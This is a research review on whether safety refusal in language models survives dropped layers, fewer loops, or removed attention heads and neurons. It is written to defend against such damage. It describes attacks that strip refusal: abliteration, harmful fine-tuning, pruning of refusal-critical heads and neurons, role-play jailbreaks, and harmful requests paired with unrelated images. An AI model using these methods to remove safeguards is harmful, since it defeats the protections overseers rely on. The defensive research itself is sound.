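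LayerSkip's effect on the complete model varied with the type of training. The largest losses came from continuing to pretrain finished models at a maximum drop rate of 0.1.

| Model | Additional training | Knowledge test, before and after | School maths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52 billion tokens | 46.0% → 43.1% | 14.3% → 12.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52 billion tokens | 55.2% → 53.7% | 29.3% → 27.4% |
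| Llama 3 8B | 419 billion tokens | 66.5% → 60.5% | 54.2% → 45.0% |

A smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, fell from 31.2% to 24.8% on the knowledge test, about the level of guessing. The paper suggests that the Llama 3 models declined more because their middle layers were harder to adapt. Before LayerSkip training, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 110,000 on Wikipedia text at half depth, against 1,900 for Llama 2 7B. Llama 3 had been trained on four times as much text, and longer training had also made the middle layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse at producing output. If the explanation is right, adding layer dropout after initial training will be harder in more heavily trained models.

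The "before" scores belong to the original models, which had none of the additional training, so some of the losses may come from the new training data rather than from LayerSkip. At full depth, Llama 3 8B became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text (perplexity fell from 5.63 to 5.38), but its knowledge and maths scores dropped.

The other experiments had proper controls and found smaller losses in accuracy. Pretraining from scratch with LayerSkip on 26 billion tokens lowered full-depth accuracy slightly on some tasks and raised it on others. A Llama 1 model fine-tuned on code with LayerSkip did almost as well as one fine-tuned the same way without it. When the 24-layer model was fine-tuned on structured commands, LayerSkip lowered its full-depth accuracy from 85.9% to 82.9% but raised its half-depth accuracy from 0% to 77%.

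LayerSkip models generated text 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast. Their early layers draft several tokens, and the remaining layers then check the whole draft at once.

*Don't Drop Dropout* measures the harm from layer dropout itself much more carefully. Elhoushi and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay for different drop rates, then compared schedules that save the same amount of training compute. The table shows how much each schedule changed the loss of a 906-million-parameter model. Positive figures mean worse predictions.

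| Training compute saved | Same rate in every layer | Higher rates in later layers | Higher rates in later layers, falling to zero during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.54% | +0.42% | −0.06% |
| 10% | +1.26% | +1.01% | +0.10% |
| 20% | +2.82% | +2.34% | +1.55% |

Increasing model size from 503 million to 906 million parameters, with proportionally more training data, lowered the loss from 2.110 to 1.953. Dropping each layer 20% of the time raised the larger model's loss by 2.82%, to 2.008, cancelling about a third of that improvement.

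The better schedules avoid most of this increase in loss, which also shrinks as models grow. A uniform dropout rate of 0.1 raised the loss by 1.62% at 271 million parameters, 1.48% at 503 million and 1.26% at 906 million. In larger runs, Elhoushi and colleagues saved up to 25% of training compute with a similar or lower loss.

### Ordinary dropout and the editing of facts

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) reported less favourable results for ordinary dropout in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia, which writes text from left to right, on a single pass over the data. Models trained without dropout did better at predicting text, judging grammar and answering questions. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also hurt performance.

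This seems to conflict with the success of schedules that reduce layer dropout over time, but the methods differ. Liu and colleagues dropped individual numbers at a fixed rate, then stopped dropout abruptly, and kept the other training settings the same with and without dropout. Elhoushi and colleagues dropped whole layers, lowered the rates gradually and tuned the other settings.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether dropout makes facts harder to edit, which bears more directly on redundancy. If a model stores several copies of a fact, changing one copy should not be enough. They tried to make BERT models give wrong answers to factual questions, for instance by swapping the capitals of two countries, and then tested the change on new wordings of the question. They used two editing methods:

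- MEND trains a helper network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change in the model's weights.
- ReFT leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal vectors along a few dimensions at selected layers.

With enough pretraining, MEND worked significantly better on models trained without dropout, although the paper calls them only "slightly more editable". ReFT worked equally well on both kinds of model. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that dropout led the models to store "multiple independent copies" of facts, but they did not locate or count any copies. The dropout models were also less capable in general, which could make any edit less successful. The equal results with ReFT count against that explanation.

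The two editing methods roughly correspond to two attacks on refusal. Harmful fine-tuning uses gradients to change weights, as MEND does, while abliteration deletes a direction from the residual stream, which is closer to ReFT. If the analogy holds, dropout might make refusal slightly harder to remove by fine-tuning but no harder to remove by abliteration. The lack of protection against abliteration would fit the earlier argument that backups in different layers don't help if they all write along one direction. The slight protection against fine-tuning is weak support for the proposal, because an attacker can keep training until the model complies and doesn't have to preserve unrelated facts, whereas MEND does.

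### Needed parameters or unused depth

Whether redundancy is worth its drawbacks depends partly on whether a model has spare capacity. On one view it has none, and a parameter that stores a second copy of something can't store anything new. A more redundant model should then store less knowledge or be worse at reasoning.

*One Model, Many Depths* reports an extreme case in which a very large penalty for dissimilar updates led an image-producing model to give nearly identical outputs with all its layers or with 11 of them removed. Its image quality was 14.16 decibels either way, compared with 17.52 for a model without the penalty at full depth. The penalized model could tolerate missing layers because its layers no longer contributed anything different.

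The other view is that deep models have a lot of unused depth. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue that later layers have little influence because the residual stream gets longer as layers add to it. Suppose the stream starts as a vector of length 1 and each layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1. The first layer turns the stream by 45 degrees. By layer 32 the stream is about 5.7 long, so the same addition turns it by only 10 degrees. Figliolia and Millidge call this "wasted capacity" and propose an architecture in which every layer can have a similar influence.

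Their argument is only partly encouraging for backups. If late layers are idle because they have little influence, they are also a poor place for a backup that must change the model's answer. And if developers adopt architectures that use those layers, fewer idle layers will be left for redundancy.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, locate the spare capacity in individual neurons and attention channels, which they call units. They score each unit by how much its activity varies across sample texts, multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights. Low-scoring units are redundant, and they propose using these as an "alignment budget", so that training a model to behave well doesn't overwrite its other abilities. They tested this on Llama-7B by training only the most redundant 20% of its units to follow instructions and freezing the rest.

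| Llama-7B | School maths | Knowledge test | Helpfulness, first reply (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 9.2% | 32.2% | 1.3 |
| All parameters trained | 8.8% | 37.8% | 2.8 |
| Only redundant units trained | 13.4% | 33.7% | 3.5 |

Training only the redundant units was enough to make the model more helpful, but the results don't show that this avoided a serious loss of ability. Training all the parameters lowered the maths score by only 0.4 points, so most of the difference in maths is an unexplained gain from training only the redundant units. The model trained that way also had twice as many training passes and gained much less on the knowledge test. The experiment covered general instruction-following, and Li and Kim expect the result to hold for safety training but did not test it.

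Li and Kim's other measurements suggest that a backup for refusal could be small. Removing 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the success rate of attacks from 18% to 84% when the model had no system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). Three more copies of those units would take up about 4% of the model, less than the 14.8% that Li and Kim classed as redundant. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three copies would also take up about 4%, and 6.6% was redundant. However, most units in both models served both safety and general ability, so a complete backup would also need some of the units that help the model understand requests.

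*Don't Drop Dropout* found that layer dropout reduces performance less in larger models and when later layers drop out more often, as we would expect if large models have spare depth near the end. The schedule matters even more. With 10% of compute saved, lowering the dropout rates to zero by the end of training cut the performance penalty from 1.01% to 0.10%, and the model kept most of its advantage at early exit. This suggests that much of the penalty comes from disrupting the last part of training rather than from the redundancy itself. But those models may have lost other kinds of tolerance once dropout stopped. That would be a drawback for refusal, which models learn late.

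Layer dropout also can't direct spare capacity to refusal alone. It penalises dependence on any single layer for everything in the training data, including grammar, facts and arithmetic. A developer may need only a few backups for refusal, but the model will also use capacity on backups for everything else.

### What the costs mean for a short safety fine-tune

Saving a quarter of the compute matters when pretraining a large model, but hardly at all when fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. For safety training, tolerance of damage is the only benefit that counts, and a developer should weigh it against any ability the model loses when all its layers run.

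The main argument against dropout in pretraining is weaker for safety fine-tuning, because safety datasets are small and developers often go through them several times, which risks overfitting. Liu and colleagues themselves left dropout on when they fine-tuned their models for two or three passes. According to the LayerSkip paper, Google likewise pretrained PaLM without dropout but used a rate of 0.1 when fine-tuning it on small datasets.

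Another problem is that a short fine-tune rarely trains the complete network. With a uniform drop rate of 0.2 in a 32-layer model, only about 8 of Coalson and Hong's 9,700 training examples would pass through every layer in each epoch, compared with about 330 at a rate of 0.1. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, the lower rate also raised the loss less than half as much as the higher one, and in the toy model it still favoured about three carriers of refusal. A rate near 0.1 therefore looks like a better starting point than the 0.2 used in LayerDrop.

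The model may also have too little time to adapt. Even the small command-writing task in the LayerSkip experiments took 5,800 updates with at least 32 examples each. That is more than 185,000 examples, counting repeats, or about 19 passes over Coalson and Hong's data. The model still scored 3 points lower at full depth, though that drop includes the effect of the early-exit loss.

Raising the drop rate gradually might help a model that has always used every layer adapt to running without some of them. *Don't Drop Dropout* cites a 2024 study by Hillier and colleagues that found increasing schedules better for fine-tuning, the opposite of what works best in pretraining. Elhoushi and colleagues left layer dropout during fine-tuning to future work, so we don't know which schedule is best for safety training or how much performance the model would lose. The direct test, with and without layer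 dropout, could also measure that loss if it compared both versions at full depth on maths and knowledge.

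## Safety training at randomly chosen depths

In the closest published experiment to the proposal, Azizi and colleagues trained looped models to refuse at randomly chosen depths. One of these models, Ouro-1.4B, has a block of 24 layers and runs it up to four times. If $f$ is the whole block, $x$ is the input and $h_k$ is the stream after $k$ loops, then

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$$

The output step can read the stream after any loop, so an operator who wants cheaper or faster answers can run two loops instead of four without changing any weights.

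### What disappears with fewer loops

Azizi and colleagues gave Ouro models 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests at each depth. The "Thinking" versions of Ouro received extra training in reasoning. The safety figures below exclude replies that a filter flagged as repetitive.

| Model | Loops | Maths score | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 78.3% | 0.74 | 7.9% |
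| Ouro-1.4B | 2 | 70.0% | 0.57 | 23.6% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 77.5% | 0.83 | 3.8% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 69.2% | 0.64 | 20.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 80.0% | 0.83 | 3.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 78.3% | 0.80 | 5.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 51.7% | 0.46 | 34.4% |

At half depth, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its maths score but helped with more than five times as many harmful requests as at full depth. The larger model changed little until it ran only a single loop. When asked how to commit insider trading, it wrote in its reasoning that this was illegal but still listed the steps.

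In a second measurement, which did not use automatic judges, the experimenters compared the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with the probability of a refusal for each request. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, complying was more probable than refusing on 40.5% of harmful requests at four loops and 77.0% at one loop, while the figure for harmless requests was nearly the same (76.0% and 78.0%). Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no such effect, so the evidence for that model comes only from the judged replies.

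*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, measured safety at one to eight loops and found that answers to harmful requests became safer with more loops, although Azizi and colleagues write that no earlier work had measured safety at different loop counts. The Ouro paper offers a different explanation. Harmful and harmless requests looked more clearly separated in the stream after more loops, so it suggests that a shallow model distinguishes them poorly.

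The later experiment counts against that explanation. A simple classifier applied to Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's stream scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four, where 1 is perfect. The Ouro paper had examined only the main patterns of variation in the stream, which can hide a smaller difference that a classifier easily detects.

The refusal direction does change with depth. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the direction after one loop had a cosine similarity of only 0.49 with the one after four. When the experimenters added the refusal direction to the stream at one loop, the model refused 91% of harmful requests instead of 32%, and 69% of harmless ones instead of 49%. A random direction of the same length had much less effect on the gap between the two refusal rates. But in the other two models they tested, adding the refusal direction raised both rates by similar amounts, so this is not a reliable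 fix.

The models also could not be relied on to run more loops when a request was harmful. Ouro has an exit gate, a small component that determines when to stop looping. At the setting that stops earliest, the gate in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ended looping after 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones.

### Three choices of where to apply the loss

Azizi and colleagues then turned to training. They kept Ouro-1.4B's own weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones on 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 maths problems with worked solutions. Two passes over this data in batches of 16 come to 300 updates. They trained three versions, which differed only in the loops to which they applied the loss:

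- Final-loop training applies it after the fourth loop, as in standard safety training.
- The exit-gate mixture covers all the loops, weighted by how likely the model's exit gate is to stop at each.
- Random-loop training picks one of the four loops at random for each example.

If $L_k$ is the loss when the model answers after loop $k$, random-loop training minimises, on average,

$$\frac{L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4}{4}$$

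The first set of runs gave these results:

| Training | Loops | Refusal gap | Harmless requests refused | Harmful compliance | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 1 | 0.264 | 40.0% | 27.0% | 43.3% |
| Final loop | 1 | 0.118 | 86.5% | 0.9% | 31.7% |
| Exit-gate mixture | 1 | 0.066 | 92.6% | 0.9% | 31.7% |
| Random loop | 1 | 0.399 | 58.5% | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| None (released model) | 4 | 0.737 | 15.0% | 7.9% | 78.3% |
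| Final loop | 4 | 0.741 | 23.6% | 0.4% | 80.0% |
| Exit-gate mixture | 4 | 0.737 | 23.6% | 1.2% | 84.2% |
| Random loop | 4 | 0.797 | 17.6% | 1.5% | 78.3% |

At one loop, all three kinds of training almost eliminated harmful compliance, but random-loop training caused less over-refusal than the other two. Final-loop training probably pushed the shared weights towards refusing at every depth, but taught the model to answer harmless requests only at full depth. The exit-gate mixture may have led to more over-refusal because the gate gives little weight to the first loop. At a middle setting, the released model's gate stopped after three loops on average.

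Random-loop training increased the refusal gap at one loop by about half compared with the released model. The gap was 3.4 times as large as with final-loop training, but that ratio overstates the improvement because final-loop training had made the gap smaller than in the released model.

The result at one loop is repeatable. Azizi and colleagues trained the final-loop and random-loop versions three times each, from different random starting points.

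| Loops | Gap, final loop (range) | Gap, random loop (range) | Maths, final loop | Maths, random loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 (0.024–0.118) | 0.430 (0.371–0.520) | 33.1% | 29.4% |
| 2 | 0.614 (0.539–0.669) | 0.693 (0.644–0.733) | 63.9% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 0.748 (0.713–0.768) | 0.774 (0.732–0.817) | 83.9% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 0.765 (0.741–0.800) | 0.796 (0.760–0.831) | 78.9% | 75.0% |

Random-loop training has a clear advantage only at one loop. With two or more loops, its average is still higher, but the ranges overlap. An operator trying to save money would be more likely to choose two loops than one, and at two loops random-loop training lowered the average refusal rate for harmless requests from 36.2% to 28.3%.

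### What it cost

The paper reports no loss of maths accuracy at full depth because the first random-loop run scored 78.3%, the same as the released model. But the average over three runs was 75.0%, and random-loop training scored 2 to 8 points lower than final-loop training at every depth. Each score comes from the same 120 problems, so differences of this size could be due to chance, but a small real loss is possible.

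At one loop, maths accuracy fell from 43.3% in the released model to 30.0%. Final-loop training lowered accuracy almost as much, so most of the drop comes from the safety fine-tuning rather than from the random depths.

The one-loop model is still hard to use because it refuses more than half of harmless requests and solves under a third of maths problems. Adding 700 harmless examples to the training data helped a little. In that comparison, the refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 49.5% to 46.5% when the examples were requests that merely looked dangerous, and to 42.5% when they were ordinary instructions.

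### A model with up to 32 loops

Azizi and colleagues repeated the comparison on Huginn-0125, a model trained to run an average of 32 loops. Each loop repeats only the model's middle layers.

| Loops | Gap, final loop | Gap, random loop | Harmful compliance, final loop | Harmful compliance, random loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.194 | 0.003 | 19.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | −0.050 | 0.119 | 43.2% | 2.7% |
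| 4 | 0.453 | 0.379 | 19.4% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 0.523 | 0.458 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 32 | 0.570 | 0.532 | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Random-loop training kept harmful compliance at or below 4.0% at every depth, whereas final-loop training let it rise to 19.4% at four loops. (The final-loop figures for one and two loops are less reliable, because only 12% and 43% of replies to harmful requests passed the text filter.)

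However, this benefit differs from the one in Ouro. There, both methods prevented harmful compliance at one loop, and random-loop training made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In Huginn, random-loop training reduced harmful compliance but made the model worse at this distinction at four or more loops. At one loop, the model refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate. The replication therefore supports the claim that refusal can survive a large cut in depth, but not that random-loop training helps the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

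### Jailbreaks at different depths

Running fewer loops also makes jailbreaks more effective. Without a jailbreak, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking helped with 8.0% of one set of harmful requests at full depth and 44.7% at one loop. When prompted to write as a character with no moral limits, it helped with 71.7% at full depth and 83.0% at one loop.

Azizi and colleagues tested the trained versions of Ouro-1.4B on two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The figures below are for the depth at which each version did worst.

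| Harmful compliance | Released model | Final loop | Random loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told not to apologise or refuse | 35.4% | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| Told to play an immoral character | 72.1% | 15.5% | 23.3% |

Both kinds of training helped a lot, but training at random depths gave no extra protection. The random-loop version did somewhat worse on both jailbreaks, but it also refused fewer harmless requests when playing the character (37.6% against 53.8% at full depth).

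A larger set of attacks supports the same conclusion. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) used three automated methods to search for jailbreaks against Ouro at each of its four depths, then tried every jailbreak at all four. They also compared several forms of training that start from the same safety fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Its variant LoopDPO weights the DPO loss equally across the four depths, as random-loop training does on average with its own loss.

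| Attack success rate | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 50.4% | 65.7% |
| DPO | 21.1% | 44.9% |
| LoopDPO | 21.9% | 45.2% |
| SafeBridge | 4.6% | 9.9% |

LoopDPO was no better than DPO. This is consistent with Azizi and colleagues' result at one loop. Their method mainly reduced over-refusal in Ouro and didn't improve resistance to jailbreaks either.

Wang and colleagues also found that more loops meant fewer harmful answers without a jailbreak, but not always with one. Under jailbreaks, the smaller model was fairly safe at two loops after DPO but much less so at three and four, and the larger model was most vulnerable at three. Attacks also transferred between depths. After DPO, jailbreaks designed for the larger model at two loops succeeded 66.2% of the time at three loops, slightly more often than jailbreaks designed for three.

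Their own method, SafeBridge, gives each loop after the first its own small set of adjustable numbers, which rescale and shift the output of every layer. It also feeds the stream from the second loop directly into a later one. These additions make the model only 0.02% larger. The loss uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and gives extra weight to the depth that performs worst.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered, testing the smaller model on one benchmark. Attack success rose from 4.4% to 20.8% without the loss based on safety labels, to 15.4% without the separate numbers for each loop, and to 7.7% without the direct connection. An existing method that uses the labels without adjusting for depth scored about the same as DPO, so the labels alone were not enough.

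The importance of the separate numbers suggests that it is hard to make a single set of weights produce safe behaviour at every depth. This might be easier in an ordinary transformer, because each layer already has its own weights.

### How far the result carries over to missing layers

Random-loop training is encouraging for layer dropout because a short fine-tune made refusal work at depths where it had been failing. The over-refusal after final-loop training also supports the earlier recommendation to drop layers on harmless examples as well as harmful ones, since that model was never trained to answer harmless requests at reduced depth.

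But the released Ouro-1.4B could already solve 70% of the maths problems at half depth, whereas the ordinary models in the pruning experiments could barely do maths after losing an eighth of their layers. An ordinary model would first have to learn to work with layers missing, so 300 updates would probably not be enough.

The larger problem is that random-loop training never removes any weights. Even at one loop, Ouro-1.4B runs all 24 of its layers. If only layer 13 could recognise harmful requests, it would still run in every loop at every depth, so random-loop training would never penalise the model for depending on it, whereas layer dropout would. Deleting layer 13 could then make refusal fail at all four depths.

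Skipping a loop also differs from skipping a layer. Every loop uses the same weights, so skipping the second of four loops gives the same computation as stopping after three. In an ordinary 32-layer transformer, skipping layer 8 is very different from stopping after layer 31. The direct equivalent of random-loop training in an ordinary model would be to exit after a randomly chosen layer. That resembles LayerSkip's early-exit loss, which can leave early layers as single points of failure.

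Deleting the refusal direction from a model after random-loop training could have shown whether the training adds any backup, but the paper does not report this test. In the released Ouro-1.4B, deleting the direction at full depth cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13%. The effect was smaller in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (98% to 75%) and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (95% to 89%). Random-loop training may well leave the model just as dependent on one direction, because it was meant to make that direction available at every depth, not to create a second one.

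The experiment therefore shows that training can make refusal available at every depth, not that it can make separate layers back each other up.

### Learning which layers are safe to skip

Li and Harris took nearly the opposite approach with an ordinary transformer. Their SafeDepth system leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small component, called a router, to choose which layers each token can safely skip, rather than making the model tolerate any missing layer.

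The router trains in two stages. It first learns to save computation while keeping the model's predictions close to those at full depth. The second stage looks for the decisions behind unsafe answers:

1. Take a harmful request that the model answers unsafely with some layers skipped.
2. Reverse the router's decisions at one layer for the whole prompt, and generate the answer again.
3. If the new answer is safe, repeat the test on single tokens at that layer to find which decisions mattered.
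4. Train the router to prefer the decisions that led to safe, complete answers.

If no single change works, the system tries combinations. Harmless requests serve as controls, so that the router doesn't learn to cause refusals everywhere.

| | Full depth | FlexiDepth (existing layer-skipping system) | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 30.2% |
| Unsafe answers, human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 55.4% | 25.3% |
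| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 4.4% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Maths score | 70.4% | 65.7% | 66.6% |

On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, SafeDepth undid only about a third of the harm from layer skipping. Its unsafe-answer rate was still more than three times the rate at full depth. The second stage of training lowered the rate, which was 46.8% without it. But a router can only choose among the model's existing paths, whereas layer dropout would change the model so that more of those paths led to a refusal.

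Li and Harris also investigated where FlexiDepth's safety was lost. FlexiDepth skips layers only in the second half of the model. Running all the skipped layers while the model read the prompt lowered unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 41.7% to 9.6%, compared with 36.4% when they ran only while it wrote the answer. Training a model to withstand this kind of damage therefore needs to skip layers while the model reads the request as well as while it writes the refusal, and dropping a layer for a whole example does both.

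A few layers accounted for much of the difference. In a test where FlexiDepth gave unsafe answers half the time, restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 during prompt reading reduced the rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect.

The model does not seem to need these layers to recognise harm. A classifier could identify harmful requests at layer 16 with a score of 0.946. Of 200 harmful requests, 62 registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer. Changing the router's decision so that the model skipped one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases and left the refusal in place in 170. Most refusals could therefore withstand the loss of one later layer without any special training, and layer dropout would need to fix the exceptions.

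### Early exits in an image encoder

Refusal can also fail when a model runs all of its layers but receives an unfamiliar input. LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts pictures, has a 24-layer image encoder that turns each picture into vectors for a 32-layer language model. The language model normally receives the output of the encoder's next-to-last layer. *Layer-wise Alignment* fed it the output of earlier layers instead, to imitate an encoder that exits early to save time.

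The experimenters paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures, such as a request for bomb-making instructions with a photo of a city skyline. The model refused this request when the encoder ran normally, but gave instructions when the encoder exited after layer 9 or 15. The picture had nothing to do with the request, so missing visual detail can't explain the change. The paper's explanation is that safety training had covered only vectors from the usual layer.

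Its remedy is Layer-wise Clip-PPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers using vectors from a chosen encoder layer, and a separate reward model scores the answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the language model and leaving the encoder unchanged.

| Attack success rate, averaged over exit layers | Before | After |
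|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests, each with 10 pictures | 64.6% | 38.0% |
| Held-out requests from a jailbreak collection | 50.6% | 10.5% |
| AdvBench requests with everyday photos | 62.7% | 42.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed (48.7% before, 48.2% after). The earliest exits were the hardest to repair. On the AdvBench requests, attack success fell from 83.3% to 67.9% for exits in the first eight layers, and from 51.2% to 21.6% for the last eight. The paper attributes the smaller drop in the early layers to the broken replies that early exits sometimes produce, which the reward model had not learned to score.

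Layer-wise Clip-PPO trains for one exit layer at a time, so these averages don't show that a single model can be safe at every exit. The paper leaves that to future work and warns that training for all exits together might weaken the protection at each one. A simple way to try this, based on random-loop training, would be to draw the exit layer at random for each example.

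## Dropping attention heads and neurons during safety training

Random-loop training leaves every weight in place, but several other methods switch off attention heads or feed-forward neurons in an ordinary transformer while it learns to refuse, then restore them for normal use. These methods test whether training with parts missing makes refusal harder to remove, and whether choosing those parts at random is enough, though none of them drops whole layers.

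### Dropping half the attention heads

Huang and colleagues first looked for the attention heads that matter most to refusal. For each of 50 harmful requests, they measured how strongly each head's output pointed along the refusal direction just before the answer began. They then removed the highest-scoring heads. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, and at least four of them (two in layer 12 and two in layer 16) scored near the top for every request. In their examples, removing between 20 and 50 heads turned refusals into detailed harmful answers.

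Their remedy, Attention Head-level Dropout, fine-tunes a model on 256 harmful requests and a set of harmless instructions, using the model's earlier replies as the target answers. On harmful examples, each head in every layer is dropped with probability 0.5, and the outputs of the remaining heads are doubled to compensate, while all heads stay active on harmless examples.

After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the experimenters removed attention heads. The models also resisted four automated jailbreaks that search for prompts the models won't refuse.

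| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Knowledge test | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100% | 0–0.7% | 46.4% → 45.6% | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama-3 | 74–100% | 0–1.3% | 65.0% → 63.8% | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen | 81–100% | 0–2% | 54.2% → 53.2% | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen-2 | 75–100% | 0.7–21% | 69.9% → 70.0% | 14.5% → 13.3% |

Qwen-2's 21% comes from a jailbreak that evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm. The other three jailbreaks succeeded at most 8% of the time. Over-refusal is high even in the original models because the benchmark consists of harmless requests that models often refuse. On six other tests of general ability, no model lost more than 2.5 points.

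Every comparison is with the original model rather than one given the same fine-tuning without dropout, so these results combine the effects of dropout and ten extra passes of safety training. According to a footnote, which gives no figures, drop rates of 0.1 or 0.3 can cause overfitting and hurt general ability.

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports a control of this kind for a method that masks neurons. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusal training alone cut the success rates of five jailbreaks from 15–35% to 7–11%. The full method, including masking, cut them to 1% or less. If attention heads behave similarly, much of the improvement that Huang and colleagues found may come from the extra refusal training.

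The flatter curve has another possible explanation. Because heads drop out only on harmful examples, the models may have learned the shortcut described earlier of refusing any request when parts are missing. Huang and colleagues measured over-refusal only with all the heads present, so their results can't rule this out.

Incoherent replies can also make a damaged model look safe. With 200 heads removed, the original Qwen model answered 46% of harmful requests by saying it didn't understand them.

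### A chosen mask with random dropout

Distributed Safety Alignment, the method in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, combines random dropout with a mask that always covers the neurons refusal depends on most. To find those neurons, it estimates what would happen to the refusal loss $L$ if each one were silent. For a neuron with activation $a$, the estimated change is

$$-a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

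Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and the loss falls by 0.03 for each unit that the activation rises. Silencing the neuron should then raise the loss by about 0.06, so the neuron supports refusal. The method sets negative values to zero and averages the rest over many harmful requests. Training then works as follows:

1. Switch off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons for the whole of training. In Qwen2.5-7B, this is about 1.5% of all feed-forward neurons.
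2. Drop each of the others with probability 0.15, drawing again for every token.
3. Train the feed-forward weights to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones under this damage.
4. Restore all the neurons.

The strongest pruning test repeats the search for refusal neurons in the finished model and removes about 3,700 of them. After this attack, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 harmful requests, while the trained version did so for 9. Across eight other language models, the original versions gave between 62 and 273 harmful answers, and the trained versions gave between 3 and 37. The trained Qwen2.5-7B still answered every harmless test request after pruning and solved 81.8% of maths problems, so it was neither broken nor refusing everything.

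For LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts images, the result depended on the kind of image. When the image contained a harmful instruction as written text, successful attacks after pruning fell from 228 to 20. When the image was unsafe in what it showed, they fell only from 243 to 231. Even before pruning, the trained model gave harmful answers to 182 of the 313 unsafe images, so it had much less refusal to preserve.

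Random dropout does seem to add something to the targeted mask, but less than the headline figure suggests. The same pruning attack on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 9 times when training combined the two, compared with between 21 and 38 times for plain fine-tuning, masking alone and dropout alone. These counts apparently come from one training run each. Plain fine-tuning reduced the number of successes by at least 241, compared with 270 for the combination.

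A low count of successful attacks can also come from over-refusal. When the experimenters masked 1,000 neurons instead of 8,000, the same attack never succeeded, but the model answered only 32.5% of harmless requests. The comparison with plain fine-tuning reports scores on a general science test but not the share of harmless requests answered, so some of the simpler versions might look worse if that were measured too.

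The paper also gives a mathematical reason for spreading refusal over many neurons. If neuron $j$ contributes $c_j$ to a refusal margin $r$, then removing any $n$ neurons leaves a margin of at least

$$r - \sqrt{n \sum_j c_j^2}$$

If 400 neurons share a margin of 8 equally, each contributes 0.02 and the sum of squares is 0.16. The formula then guarantees a margin of at least 4 after an attacker removes any 100 of them. If only four neurons share the margin equally, the sum of squares is 16 and the formula doesn't guarantee that any margin remains. Dropout favours a small sum of squares, but only weakly once a model refuses confidently. Like the toy model of layer dropout, the formula assumes that contributions are fixed.

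### Other ways to choose the mask

Three other methods from 2026 rely on targeted masks without heavy random dropout.

*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using each layer's neurons. On harmful examples only, it masks the neurons with unusually large weights in those classifiers, roughly 1% of the total. On harmless examples, the complete model learns to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of the original.

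NeuronGuard also uses classifiers, but masks the top 5% of neurons in every layer and reselects them every 200 steps. Developers apply it while fine-tuning a model for another task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The model learns to refuse both with and without the mask, and an additional loss keeps its output similar in the two cases.

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) compare the model's activity on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless. They select the 1% of neurons in each layer that differ most, remove them, and repeat until they have five groups. They then train the model with DPO on pairs of better and worse answers, switching off the selected neurons in stages, starting with the most important.

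| Method | Neurons masked | When it finds them | Mask also applies to harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Safety Alignment | Top 8,000 in the model, plus a random 15% of the rest | Once | Yes |
| Mask2Shield | Roughly 1% | Once | No |
| NeuronGuard | Top 5% in each layer | Every 200 steps | No |
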